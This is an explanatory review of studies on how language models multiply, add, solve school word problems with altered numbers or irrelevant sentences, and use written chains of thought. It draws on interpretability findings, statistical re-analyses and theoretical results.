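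The models were also better at some digits than others. Dziri and colleagues calculated how much knowing two digits of the question reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the answer. The last digits of the two numbers remove all the uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. For the product's second digit from either end, no pair removes more than about 11%. As expected from this, GPT-4 often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

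### A network that stores partial products

GPT-2 XL failed on problem sizes it had practised, which raises the question of whether such a network can carry out the method at all. Bai, Pres and colleagues answered this for a two-layer transformer in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (October 2025). They trained it from scratch on 80,800 examples, most of them products of two four-digit numbers, and wrote the digits from right to left so that each carry comes before the digit it affects.

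The researchers trained one copy of the network on only questions and answers. They trained another copy on examples that also included the working, which for 12 × 34 would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The second copy then had to do internally the steps it had previously written out.

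This second copy solved all 1,000 test problems. The first solved less than 1%, although it got about 81% of the digits right. Neither more training nor a 12-layer network helped. The first copy quickly learned the last two digits and the first digit of the product, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve even though a much better one exists.

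The successful network had learned to store and retrieve partial products. In the first layer, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from other tokens) picked out one digit from each number. The network stored information about each pair's product at the positions of earlier tokens, and second-layer heads retrieved the pairs needed for the next digit. For the tens digit of 47 × 86, these would include 4 with 6 and 7 with 8. The researchers could also estimate the column total tₖ far more accurately from this network's internal activity than from the failed copy's.

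They then tried to produce the method without showing any working. They kept the small network and added a second term to the loss:

loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (zₖ − tₖ)²

Here zₖ is an estimate of the column total, calculated from the output of a second-layer attention head, and λ is the weight of the new term. For 47 × 86, the targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. The network reached 99% accuracy.

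This is strong evidence that the network was deep enough for the method and that ordinary training failed to find it. The successful and unsuccessful copies had the same architecture, which counts against the suggestion in UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* that a model gets stuck without an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. The training objective alone isn't the cause either, because the successful copy also learned by next-token prediction. The difference was that its training text contained the intermediate results.

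The failure resembles the one on star graphs, but multiplication lacks the shortcut that lets a model easily copy later nodes once it has the correct earlier ones. The correct earlier digits of a product don't reveal the carry. For example, the tens digit is 4 whether its column totals 84 or 14, but the carry is 8 in the first case and 1 in the second.

The added loss works only for this task because it specifies the quantity the network should calculate. Less specific methods can also work. Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy after ordinary training on multiplication. Qiu and colleagues (2024) raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9% by combining several changes, including more layers, reversed digits and practice on short numbers first.

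### Numbers on a grid

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. Each step of school multiplication involves only a few neighbouring digits. In Wei's view, distant digits seem to matter because researchers write the numbers in a line and have a network process them in a fixed number of layers.

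Wei instead puts the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1. One belongs in the ones column, two in the twos column and one in the fours column, so the column totals are 1, 2 and 1. Carrying gives 1001, which is 9. A small network called a neural cellular automaton updates each cell based only on the cells next to it. It repeats the same update until the products are in the right places and the carrying is finished.

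The automaton had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, but it got every tested product right, including products of numbers with 4,096 binary digits. This shows that a neural network can learn local rules for carrying that work at every length tested. None of Dziri and colleagues' models learned such rules.

But the experiment doesn't show that layout caused the earlier failures. The grid contains all the partial products, and their positions determine which ones to add, so the network doesn't have to learn to select pairs of digits. It also learns from the correct result of every update, whereas ordinary training on multiplication supplies only the final answer. This supervision is closer to Bai and colleagues' added loss than to the training that failed.

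Two transformers with different position encodings, a third with none, and two other kinds of network received the same grid and training. All of them learned the single updates perfectly but failed when they had to repeat the updates on larger grids, so the layout alone was not enough. Wei replies that layout and network must fit each other and can't be judged separately, but that makes it harder to blame the failures on the layout in particular.

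The grid also doesn't remove the dependence between distant digits. Since 333 × 3 = 999 and 334 × 3 = 1,002, changing the last digit of the question can change every digit of the answer. The automaton passes this information one cell at a time, in about as many steps as the numbers have digits. A transformer that must answer immediately can't add steps for longer numbers. Wei's argument is therefore more convincing about generalising to new lengths than about the four-digit failure, which Bai and colleagues corrected while leaving the numbers in a line.

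### How models add

Large models trained on ordinary text use methods that differ from both the school algorithm and a memorised table. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another path computed the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

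When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned this explanation from people's accounts of arithmetic but had to develop its internal method without them. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated.

The part of the network that combined 6 and 9 was also active in texts that didn't mention addition. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the activity for "6 plus 9" with that for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model had learned a reusable operation, although the tracing method captures only part of what the network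 does.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less orderly mixture of methods in four older models, including Llama 3 8B. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers small enough to fit in one token. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Many such small effects added up to the answer, 158.

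Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The other patterns still supported the right answer. More relevant neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from having too few. But their combined support for the right number was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

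### Heuristics as an algorithm

A set of heuristics can still be a correct algorithm. Estimating a sum and finding its last digit always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because 85 is too far away. Using this method instead of the one taught in school isn't a reasoning failure.

The same approach fails when the estimate is too rough. Knowing that 47 × 86 is within 100 of 4,000 and ends in 2 leaves 20 possible answers, from 3,902 to 4,092, and longer products leave many more. This would explain why models often get the ends of a product right and the middle wrong. The school algorithm avoids the problem by applying the same rule to every extra column.

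Other studies suggest that models use more regular methods than the phrase "bag of heuristics" implies. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by a "clock" method, which combines two numbers like rotations. On a dial with ten positions, for instance, moving 6 places from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5. The interpretability company Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 8B seems to reuse one addition mechanism for several tasks. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February.

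Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the patterns themselves, and that models with one token per digit might work differently. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers accurately and identified the full algorithm it had learned. General training on text apparently produces a mixture of methods, and it's unclear how much of that mixture counts as an algorithm.

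Mistakes in newer models also suggest partly learned methods. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Small ones were more accurate on products that were common in text, which suggests memorisation. Larger ones more often got the last digit right and missed the answer by a multiple of 10, as people do when they make a mistake in long multiplication. In *Close enough?* (2026), one small model got only 26.5% of products of three-digit numbers right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the correct parity (odd or even), about twice the rate expected by chance. A Gemma model did not show this pattern, so different models may have learned different partial methods.

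### Written steps and code tools

Models still multiply much better when they can write out their working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several models with different amounts of reasoning, counting a product as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
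| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5's scores contradict Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that written steps can't overcome the difficulty. They argued that small errors must accumulate as a calculation gets longer, but GPT-5 made few enough of them, or corrected them. The other models' results show that being able to write out steps doesn't guarantee a correct calculation.

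A model still has to compute each written step correctly. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and got the partial products right (558 and 4,340), but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. After reinforcement learning, the same model added them correctly.

The best models of 2026 make few such mistakes on numbers of moderate length. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, asked models for seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the answer key then contained a rounded value for that product, so some of those failures may have been errors in the test. Seven products are too few to establish how reliable a model is,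 and the nine-digit one may have appeared in training data because its digit sequences are so familiar.

A model with a code tool can write one line of Python, which multiplies whole numbers of any practical length exactly, and copy the result. The model can still miscopy the numbers or choose the wrong operation. There seem to be no published figures from 2026 that isolate multiplication with a code tool. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models may use tools when they multiply, so a correct answer from a chatbot doesn't necessarily show that the network calculated it.

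## School word problems with changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

To solve a word problem, a model has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them before it calculates anything. In October 2024, a team mostly from Apple argued that language models do this by matching patterns rather than by reasoning. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made three claims about the 25 models they tested:

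1. A model's accuracy varies between versions of the same problems that differ only in their names and numbers.
2. Accuracy declines when the numbers differ from those in the published originals.
3. Accuracy drops by up to 65 percentage points when a problem includes a sentence that sounds relevant but isn't.

### Fifty versions of each problem

The original problems come from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems that require only basic arithmetic. It is public, so models may have trained on it. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, then filled in each template in 50 different ways.

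In one version, Valeria gets out 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings for her nephew. She has just bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 238 toys, and the model has to say how many balls were in the tube. If the first three numbers are a, b and c and the total is t, the answer is

t − (a + b + c)

which here is 238 − 148 = 90. Other numbers work just as well, as long as t is larger than a + b + c.

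The 5,000 resulting questions formed 50 sets, each with one version of every problem. The models saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps before answering. The table gives the average accuracy of five of them:

| | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
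| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was either towards the upper end of the range of scores on the new sets or above that range. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems longer by adding conditions. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Lowering the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes reduces the cost to $24, and then taking 25% off any bill over $10 reduces it to $18. They argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as they would expect from pattern matching, but they acknowledge that an extra condition doesn't always add exactly one step. The longer versions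 also have different logic from the originals, so lower scores on them don't show brittleness.

### Five small kiwis

The third claim attracted the most attention. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

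Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. If the word problems in the training data contain only the information needed to solve them, a model can learn to turn every number into an operation, which would work on ordinary school problems. They also noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. They conclude that the models' reasoning may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to true logical reasoning.

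The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training data. They did try to correct the mistake with better examples in the prompt. Eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the irrelevant sentence, did not restore the lost accuracy, although a few weaker models improved a lot. When the examples were instead eight other problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant sentence, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

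### How much of the variation is chance

Suppose a model has an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. Its scores on sets of 100 questions would then have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 3.8 points

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Its best and worst sets were about 15 points apart, which is normal for 50 sets with that standard deviation. Occasional mistakes would therefore be enough to explain the spread.

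Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong standard. They imagine a pupil who can answer all 10 primary-school questions on a test but none of the 10 secondary-school ones, and so scores 10 out of 20 every time. In the same way, someone who understands a problem should solve it whatever the characters are called, but Gemma 2 9B sometimes solved an original problem and failed a version with new names. Most of the models always chose the most probable next token, so random choices between tokens can't explain these failures. The models were brittle by this stricter standard, but the researchers tested no people and only assumed that people would almost never make mistakes on such problems.

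The second claim has a separate statistical problem. To test whether accuracy had declined, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the score on the original questions as if that score were exact. But a score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a decline of a few points could easily be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argues for a test that allows for uncertainty in the original score as well as the new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under that test's assumptions, but they still defend their own.

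### One hundred templates, not 5,000 questions

The 5,000 new questions are 50 versions each of 100 problems, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated questions would. If a model doesn't understand the problem about Valeria's toys, it will probably fail most of the 50 versions, and the later failures add almost nothing to the first few. An analysis that treats all 5,000 answers as independent will make the results look more certain than they are.

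Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models and took this into account. For each model, they fitted the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βv + uⱼ

where p is the probability of a correct answer, v is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and uⱼ allows each template j to have its own difficulty. A negative β means that the model does worse on new versions of the same problems. They then drew 100 templates at random, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula again. They did this 2,000 times to see how much β depended on which templates were included.

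Accuracy fell significantly in 8 of the 20 models, meaning that for each, chance alone would produce a drop that large less than 5% of the time. But with 20 tests at that level, about one would be significant by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 did worse on the new versions. The average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, which is too small to establish in a single model with only 100 templates. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to do worse on the new ones.

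Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new questions tend to be larger, which may make them harder, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. For four of the eight models, the decline was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. Losing significance doesn't always mean that the numbers explained the decline. For Gemma 2B, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.42 times those on an original before the adjustment and 0.49 times afterwards, so most of the estimated decline remained.

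Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the arithmetic one version of Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions was correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. Over four calculations, that difference lowers the chance of getting them all right from about 95.7% to 93.4%. This is a drop of more than two points, and the same model's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points when Długosz and colleagues tested it.

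The repeated experiment also raises doubts about some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a fall of 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, but Długosz and colleagues measured a fall of only 0.3. They suspect the models have been updated since. Another possibility is a mistake in the original table, which gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version exactly the same average and spread on the new questions. Four other pairs of models have identical entries, so some figures may be copies.

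### Different models, different mistakes

To find out why the eight models declined, Długosz and colleagues changed how the worked examples in the prompt presented their solutions. Some were in reworded prose, and some first listed the given quantities. Others were short Python programs, so the model had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic. Five of the models showed distinct patterns:

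| | When accuracy fell significantly on new versions | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | With all prose solutions, but not with programs | Arithmetic with larger numbers |
| Gemma 2B | With the original and reworded prose, but not when solutions listed the quantities first | Losing track of which number belongs to which object |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B | Only with the original prose | Patterns learned from the training data |
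| Llama 3 8B | Only with the original prose, but it often gave no answer in the other prose formats | Difficulty following a new format while solving the problem |

Phi-2 is the most informative case because its decline was the largest and the only one to remain after the correction. When it wrote programs in the simpler of two formats, it solved 63.0% of the original problems and 66.6% of the new versions. It could evidently set up the new problems about as well as the old ones, so its failures in prose probably came from weak arithmetic, which models also show in long multiplication, rather than from choosing the wrong steps.

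The other explanations are more speculative. Gemma 2B's decline disappeared when the solutions listed the quantities first, but partly because its accuracy on the original problems was only 12%, compared with 19% in the original solution format. Długosz and colleagues describe the causes as hypotheses that would need to be checked inside the networks.

A single wrong answer can also combine several mistakes. On the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral 7B was right to add the first three numbers but got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total given in the problem from this sum instead of the other way round, got −80, and concluded that the problem must contain an error.

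Only two of the eight models therefore behaved mainly as the pattern-matching explanation predicts. All 20 models are openly available, have at most 27 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. Długosz and colleagues also did not test the irrelevant sentences, which had caused much larger drops.

### When a sentence is really irrelevant

People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader who learns that five kiwis were unusually small may suspect that they shouldn't be counted. Subtracting them could then be a reasonable guess about what the writer meant rather than a failure of logic.

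An informal replication in 2026 tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant sentences, so Opus 4.6 wrote one for each of 1,000 questions, using the published examples as a guide, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original experiment.

GPT-5.5 then classed each of the 945 sentences as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One of these described a shop's discount on large orders, in a problem where the order is too small to qualify. One of the rejected sentences said that a review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which would affect the score. On the 117 remaining questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

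If the same ambiguity affected Apple's sentences, GPT-4o's fall from 94.9% to 63.1% is much weaker evidence about its reasoning than it seemed. The replication can't show whether it affected them, because nobody outside Apple can check the original sentences. The published examples suggest that at least some were fair. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks how much he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The word "now" makes last year's prices irrelevant, so the answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

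The audit has its own weaknesses. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the sentences, while Opus 4.6 accepted 36%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared with either model's selection, which makes the result more convincing. But GPT-5.5 also rejected a sentence about last month's sale price, which is as irrelevant as last year's prices were in the problem about Liam. The audit may therefore have removed some of the tempting but irrelevant sentences that are most important for the test.

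The language models used as judges may also class a sentence as irrelevant only when language models can easily ignore it, and the tested models would then do well on the remaining questions. Human judges would be a better check. With only 117 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the replication rules out a drop of 30 points but not one of 3 or 4.

Ambiguity is also a poor explanation for the smallest models' failures. Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did not improve when given eight problems solved by ignoring an extra sentence, although a reader would have learned from those examples to ignore the next one.

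Formal deduction avoids this ambiguity, because a rule that plays no part in a proof is irrelevant however one reads it. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on four-step deductions surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most were stable with up to 32 irrelevant rules, though Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90%. With 128, the three weakest models, all small, still scored 80%. Irrelevant information can therefore mislead small models even when nothing is ambiguous, but these declines are much smaller than those on Apple's word problems.

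### Rewording and typing errors

Rewording a problem can also change a model's accuracy. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrote the situations in school problems, often changing the facts of the story while keeping the calculations and the answer the same. All 14 recent models tested did worse on the rewritten problems. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that the effect of rewording mathematics problems depended on the model. Qwen3-32B fell from 89.2% to 84.8% and a version of Claude Opus from 75.4% to 72.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 96% before and after rewording.

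The broadest recent test is by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They changed the wording or appearance of questions from six multiple-choice tests, including tests of logic, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points two commercial models lost under the most harmful change of each kind:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning |
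|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Typing errors, extra spaces, missing or split words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the question | 1.87 | 0.77 |

These figures exaggerate the typical effect because they cover only the worst version of each change. With one of the three kinds of paraphrase, Claude's accuracy rose slightly. GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. GPT-5 was running at its lowest reasoning setting.

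The typing errors were severe too, because each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling. According to checks by people and a language model, the questions almost always kept the information needed for the answer, but a text can become harder to read even if its meaning stays the same. A drop of several points under these conditions is therefore less surprising than the same drop after a clean paraphrase, and it is weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

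Writing out the reasoning helped Claude only slightly. In a separate comparison that used typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, Claude lost 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it reasoned first. Another language model graded the written reasoning and rated it lower when the question was damaged.

Romanou and colleagues also tested two open models on GSM8K. Adding quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the question cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%. Adding a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 54% to 66%. But both starting scores are suspiciously low, since models as small as 4 billion parameters scored over 80% on GSM8K in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiment. Some of the apparent brittleness may therefore come from how the prompt requested answers or how the software extracted them.

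### What remains of the three claims

The models from 2024 solved some versions of a problem and failed others with the same logic, so the first claim is true of them in that sense. But occasional mistakes could produce this much variation, so it doesn't distinguish pattern matching from a method applied unreliably. Such variation persists in newer models, though a clean paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy very little.

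The second claim probably holds for small open models from 2024 and earlier, with an average decline of about five points. Larger numbers and weak arithmetic explain part of that decline. The claim does not hold for GPT-4o, which scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions, or for o1-mini, which did slightly better on the new versions.

The third claim is the best evidence of a shortcut in the smallest models, which kept using irrelevant numbers even after seeing examples solved without them. For GPT-4o, the size of the effect is unknown until Apple releases the sentences it used. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no large drop once the ambiguous sentences were removed, so the claim should not be extended to models of their generation.

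## Chains of thought: where written steps help and where they fail

In most tests on school word problems, the models wrote out their steps before answering. Writing out steps greatly improved GPT-5's long multiplication, but it barely reduced the effect of typos on Claude Opus 4.5's performance. Theorists have proved that written steps can make a model more powerful, but researchers still disagree about how models use them in practice.

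### What the theorems prove

The fixed number of layers limits how much a model can do in sequence before it writes a token. Theorists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. With realistic numerical precision, a single forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if some of its gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

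Each written token brings another pass. How much this adds depends on how the number of written tokens grows with n, the length of the input:

| Number of written tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or growing like log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Growing like n | Everything a computer can do in time proportional to n, but nothing that needs much more than n² |
| Growing like any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

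Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed where the extra power comes from by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one move. To find out which symbol is under the head, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the head wrote then. It does all this in one forward pass, so it never has to store the tape.

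Li and colleagues give an example of a problem that needs written steps, which is to combine a long list of rearrangements of five objects. With five cups in a row, a short list might look like this:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the middle three | E C A B D |
| Swap the first and last | D C A B E |

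A model that writes down the new order after each instruction has only one easy step to do at a time. A model that must answer immediately has to combine all the instructions in a single pass. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million, so a long enough list will need more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows. Nobody has ruled out a method that needs fewer rounds, so the result rests on a standard but unproved assumption about circuits. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it was still an open question in August 2026 whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

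*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Feng and colleagues (2023) that relies on the same kind of assumption. A transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length and solve every system of linear equations in modular arithmetic if it writes out enough steps, but it can't do either without written steps.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without any such assumption that longer chains can solve more problems. If r(n) is the number of steps allowed, and is at least n, then for any ε above 0:

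CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

CoT(r(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n), and ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and more. For example, transformers can solve some problems when the number of steps grows like n^1.01 that they can't solve when it grows like n.

The proof starts from a classic theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. Computers and chains of thought can simulate each other without slowing down too much, so a large enough increase in the length of a chain must also let a model solve more problems. To extend this result to small increases, Le and colleagues add meaningless symbols to the input. If one small increase didn't help, the padding would imply that the next one didn't either, and so on up to the large increase, which would contradict the first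 result.

These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't show that a transformer can learn to use written steps effectively. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit. A network with several dozen layers might be able to carry out the 20 rounds needed to combine a million instructions, so the theorems don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

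### Letter puzzles with new combinations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought works only for questions that resemble the model's training data. They trained small transformers from scratch on puzzles that use two operations on strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, as in the shift cipher that GPT-4 knew well. F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end.

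In a typical puzzle, the model sees "APPL" followed by F1 and F2. It writes the intermediate string, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. The models solved every test puzzle when it used the same combination of operations as their training data. When the combination was new, this happened:

| Combinations in training | Combination tested | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
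| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models applied the operations in the wrong order, the one they had learned, but still reached the right answer because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues then added a third operation that reverses the string. The order of reversal and F2 does affect the result, and models trained on one order got no answers right on the other.

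Even the 0.01% in the first two rows was a coincidence. F1 and F2 both turn "ANAN" into "NANA", so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

A model can carry out every step in its chain of thought correctly and still get the wrong answer if one of them is not the step requested. One model had learned only F1, which moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, followed by F2, which moves the first letter to the end. The researchers asked it to apply F1 twice to "HUSP". It correctly wrote "UHFC" for the first step, but then labelled the second step F2, applied it and answered "HFCU". The right answer was "HUSP", because moving 13 places twice brings every letter back to where it started.

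Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copy patterns from training instead of reasoning. Their results support this, but they also have a simpler explanation. This model never needed to read the second instruction in training, because it was always F2. The larger training sets had a narrower gap of the same kind. In the first row of the table, F2 was always followed by F1, so a model had to read the second instruction only when the first was F1. In the second row, F1 was always followed by F2, so it had to read the second only when the first was F2. Each test used the one combination on which this shortcut fails.

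The models had evidently learned the individual operations. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of an unseen combination, a share of about 0.015% was enough for the models to generalise quickly. They describe such training as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar questions. But so few examples can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. If a model already knew both operations, the new examples probably taught it what the instruction meant rather than a new skill.

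### New lengths and altered questions

Models trained on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to write four-letter answers. Given "IGLLQ" with F1 and F2, one model answered "TYYV", the right answer for the first four letters, instead of "TYYDV". Performance on other lengths improved when the researchers grouped the training text to give the model a range of lengths.

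Changing the number of steps caused a similar failure. One model had always applied F1 twice, and the researchers asked it to apply F1 once to "AABD". The correct answer is "NNOQ". The model wrote "NNOQ" as part of a longer intermediate string, but then applied F1 again and returned to "AABD".

The format test is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the questions, and accuracy fell steadily as they changed more tokens. It fell most when the changes affected the letters or the instructions. But deleting a letter or an instruction creates a different puzzle with a different answer, and often a different length. A low score on the altered puzzles therefore doesn't establish that the model is brittle, because a test of brittleness has to keep the logic the same.

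### Whether small models stand for large ones

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They then trained two larger models, which had already learned from ordinary text, on the puzzles:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combination seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Combination with one unknown operation | 0% | 0% |
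| Only unknown operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% of tokens altered | 32.3% | 9.96% |

These results show that the failure also occurs in larger networks, but they are much weaker evidence about how large models reason in ordinary use. Both models were trained for 24,000 further rounds on one narrow type of puzzle, which could have taught them a fixed response even if they had used more flexible methods before.

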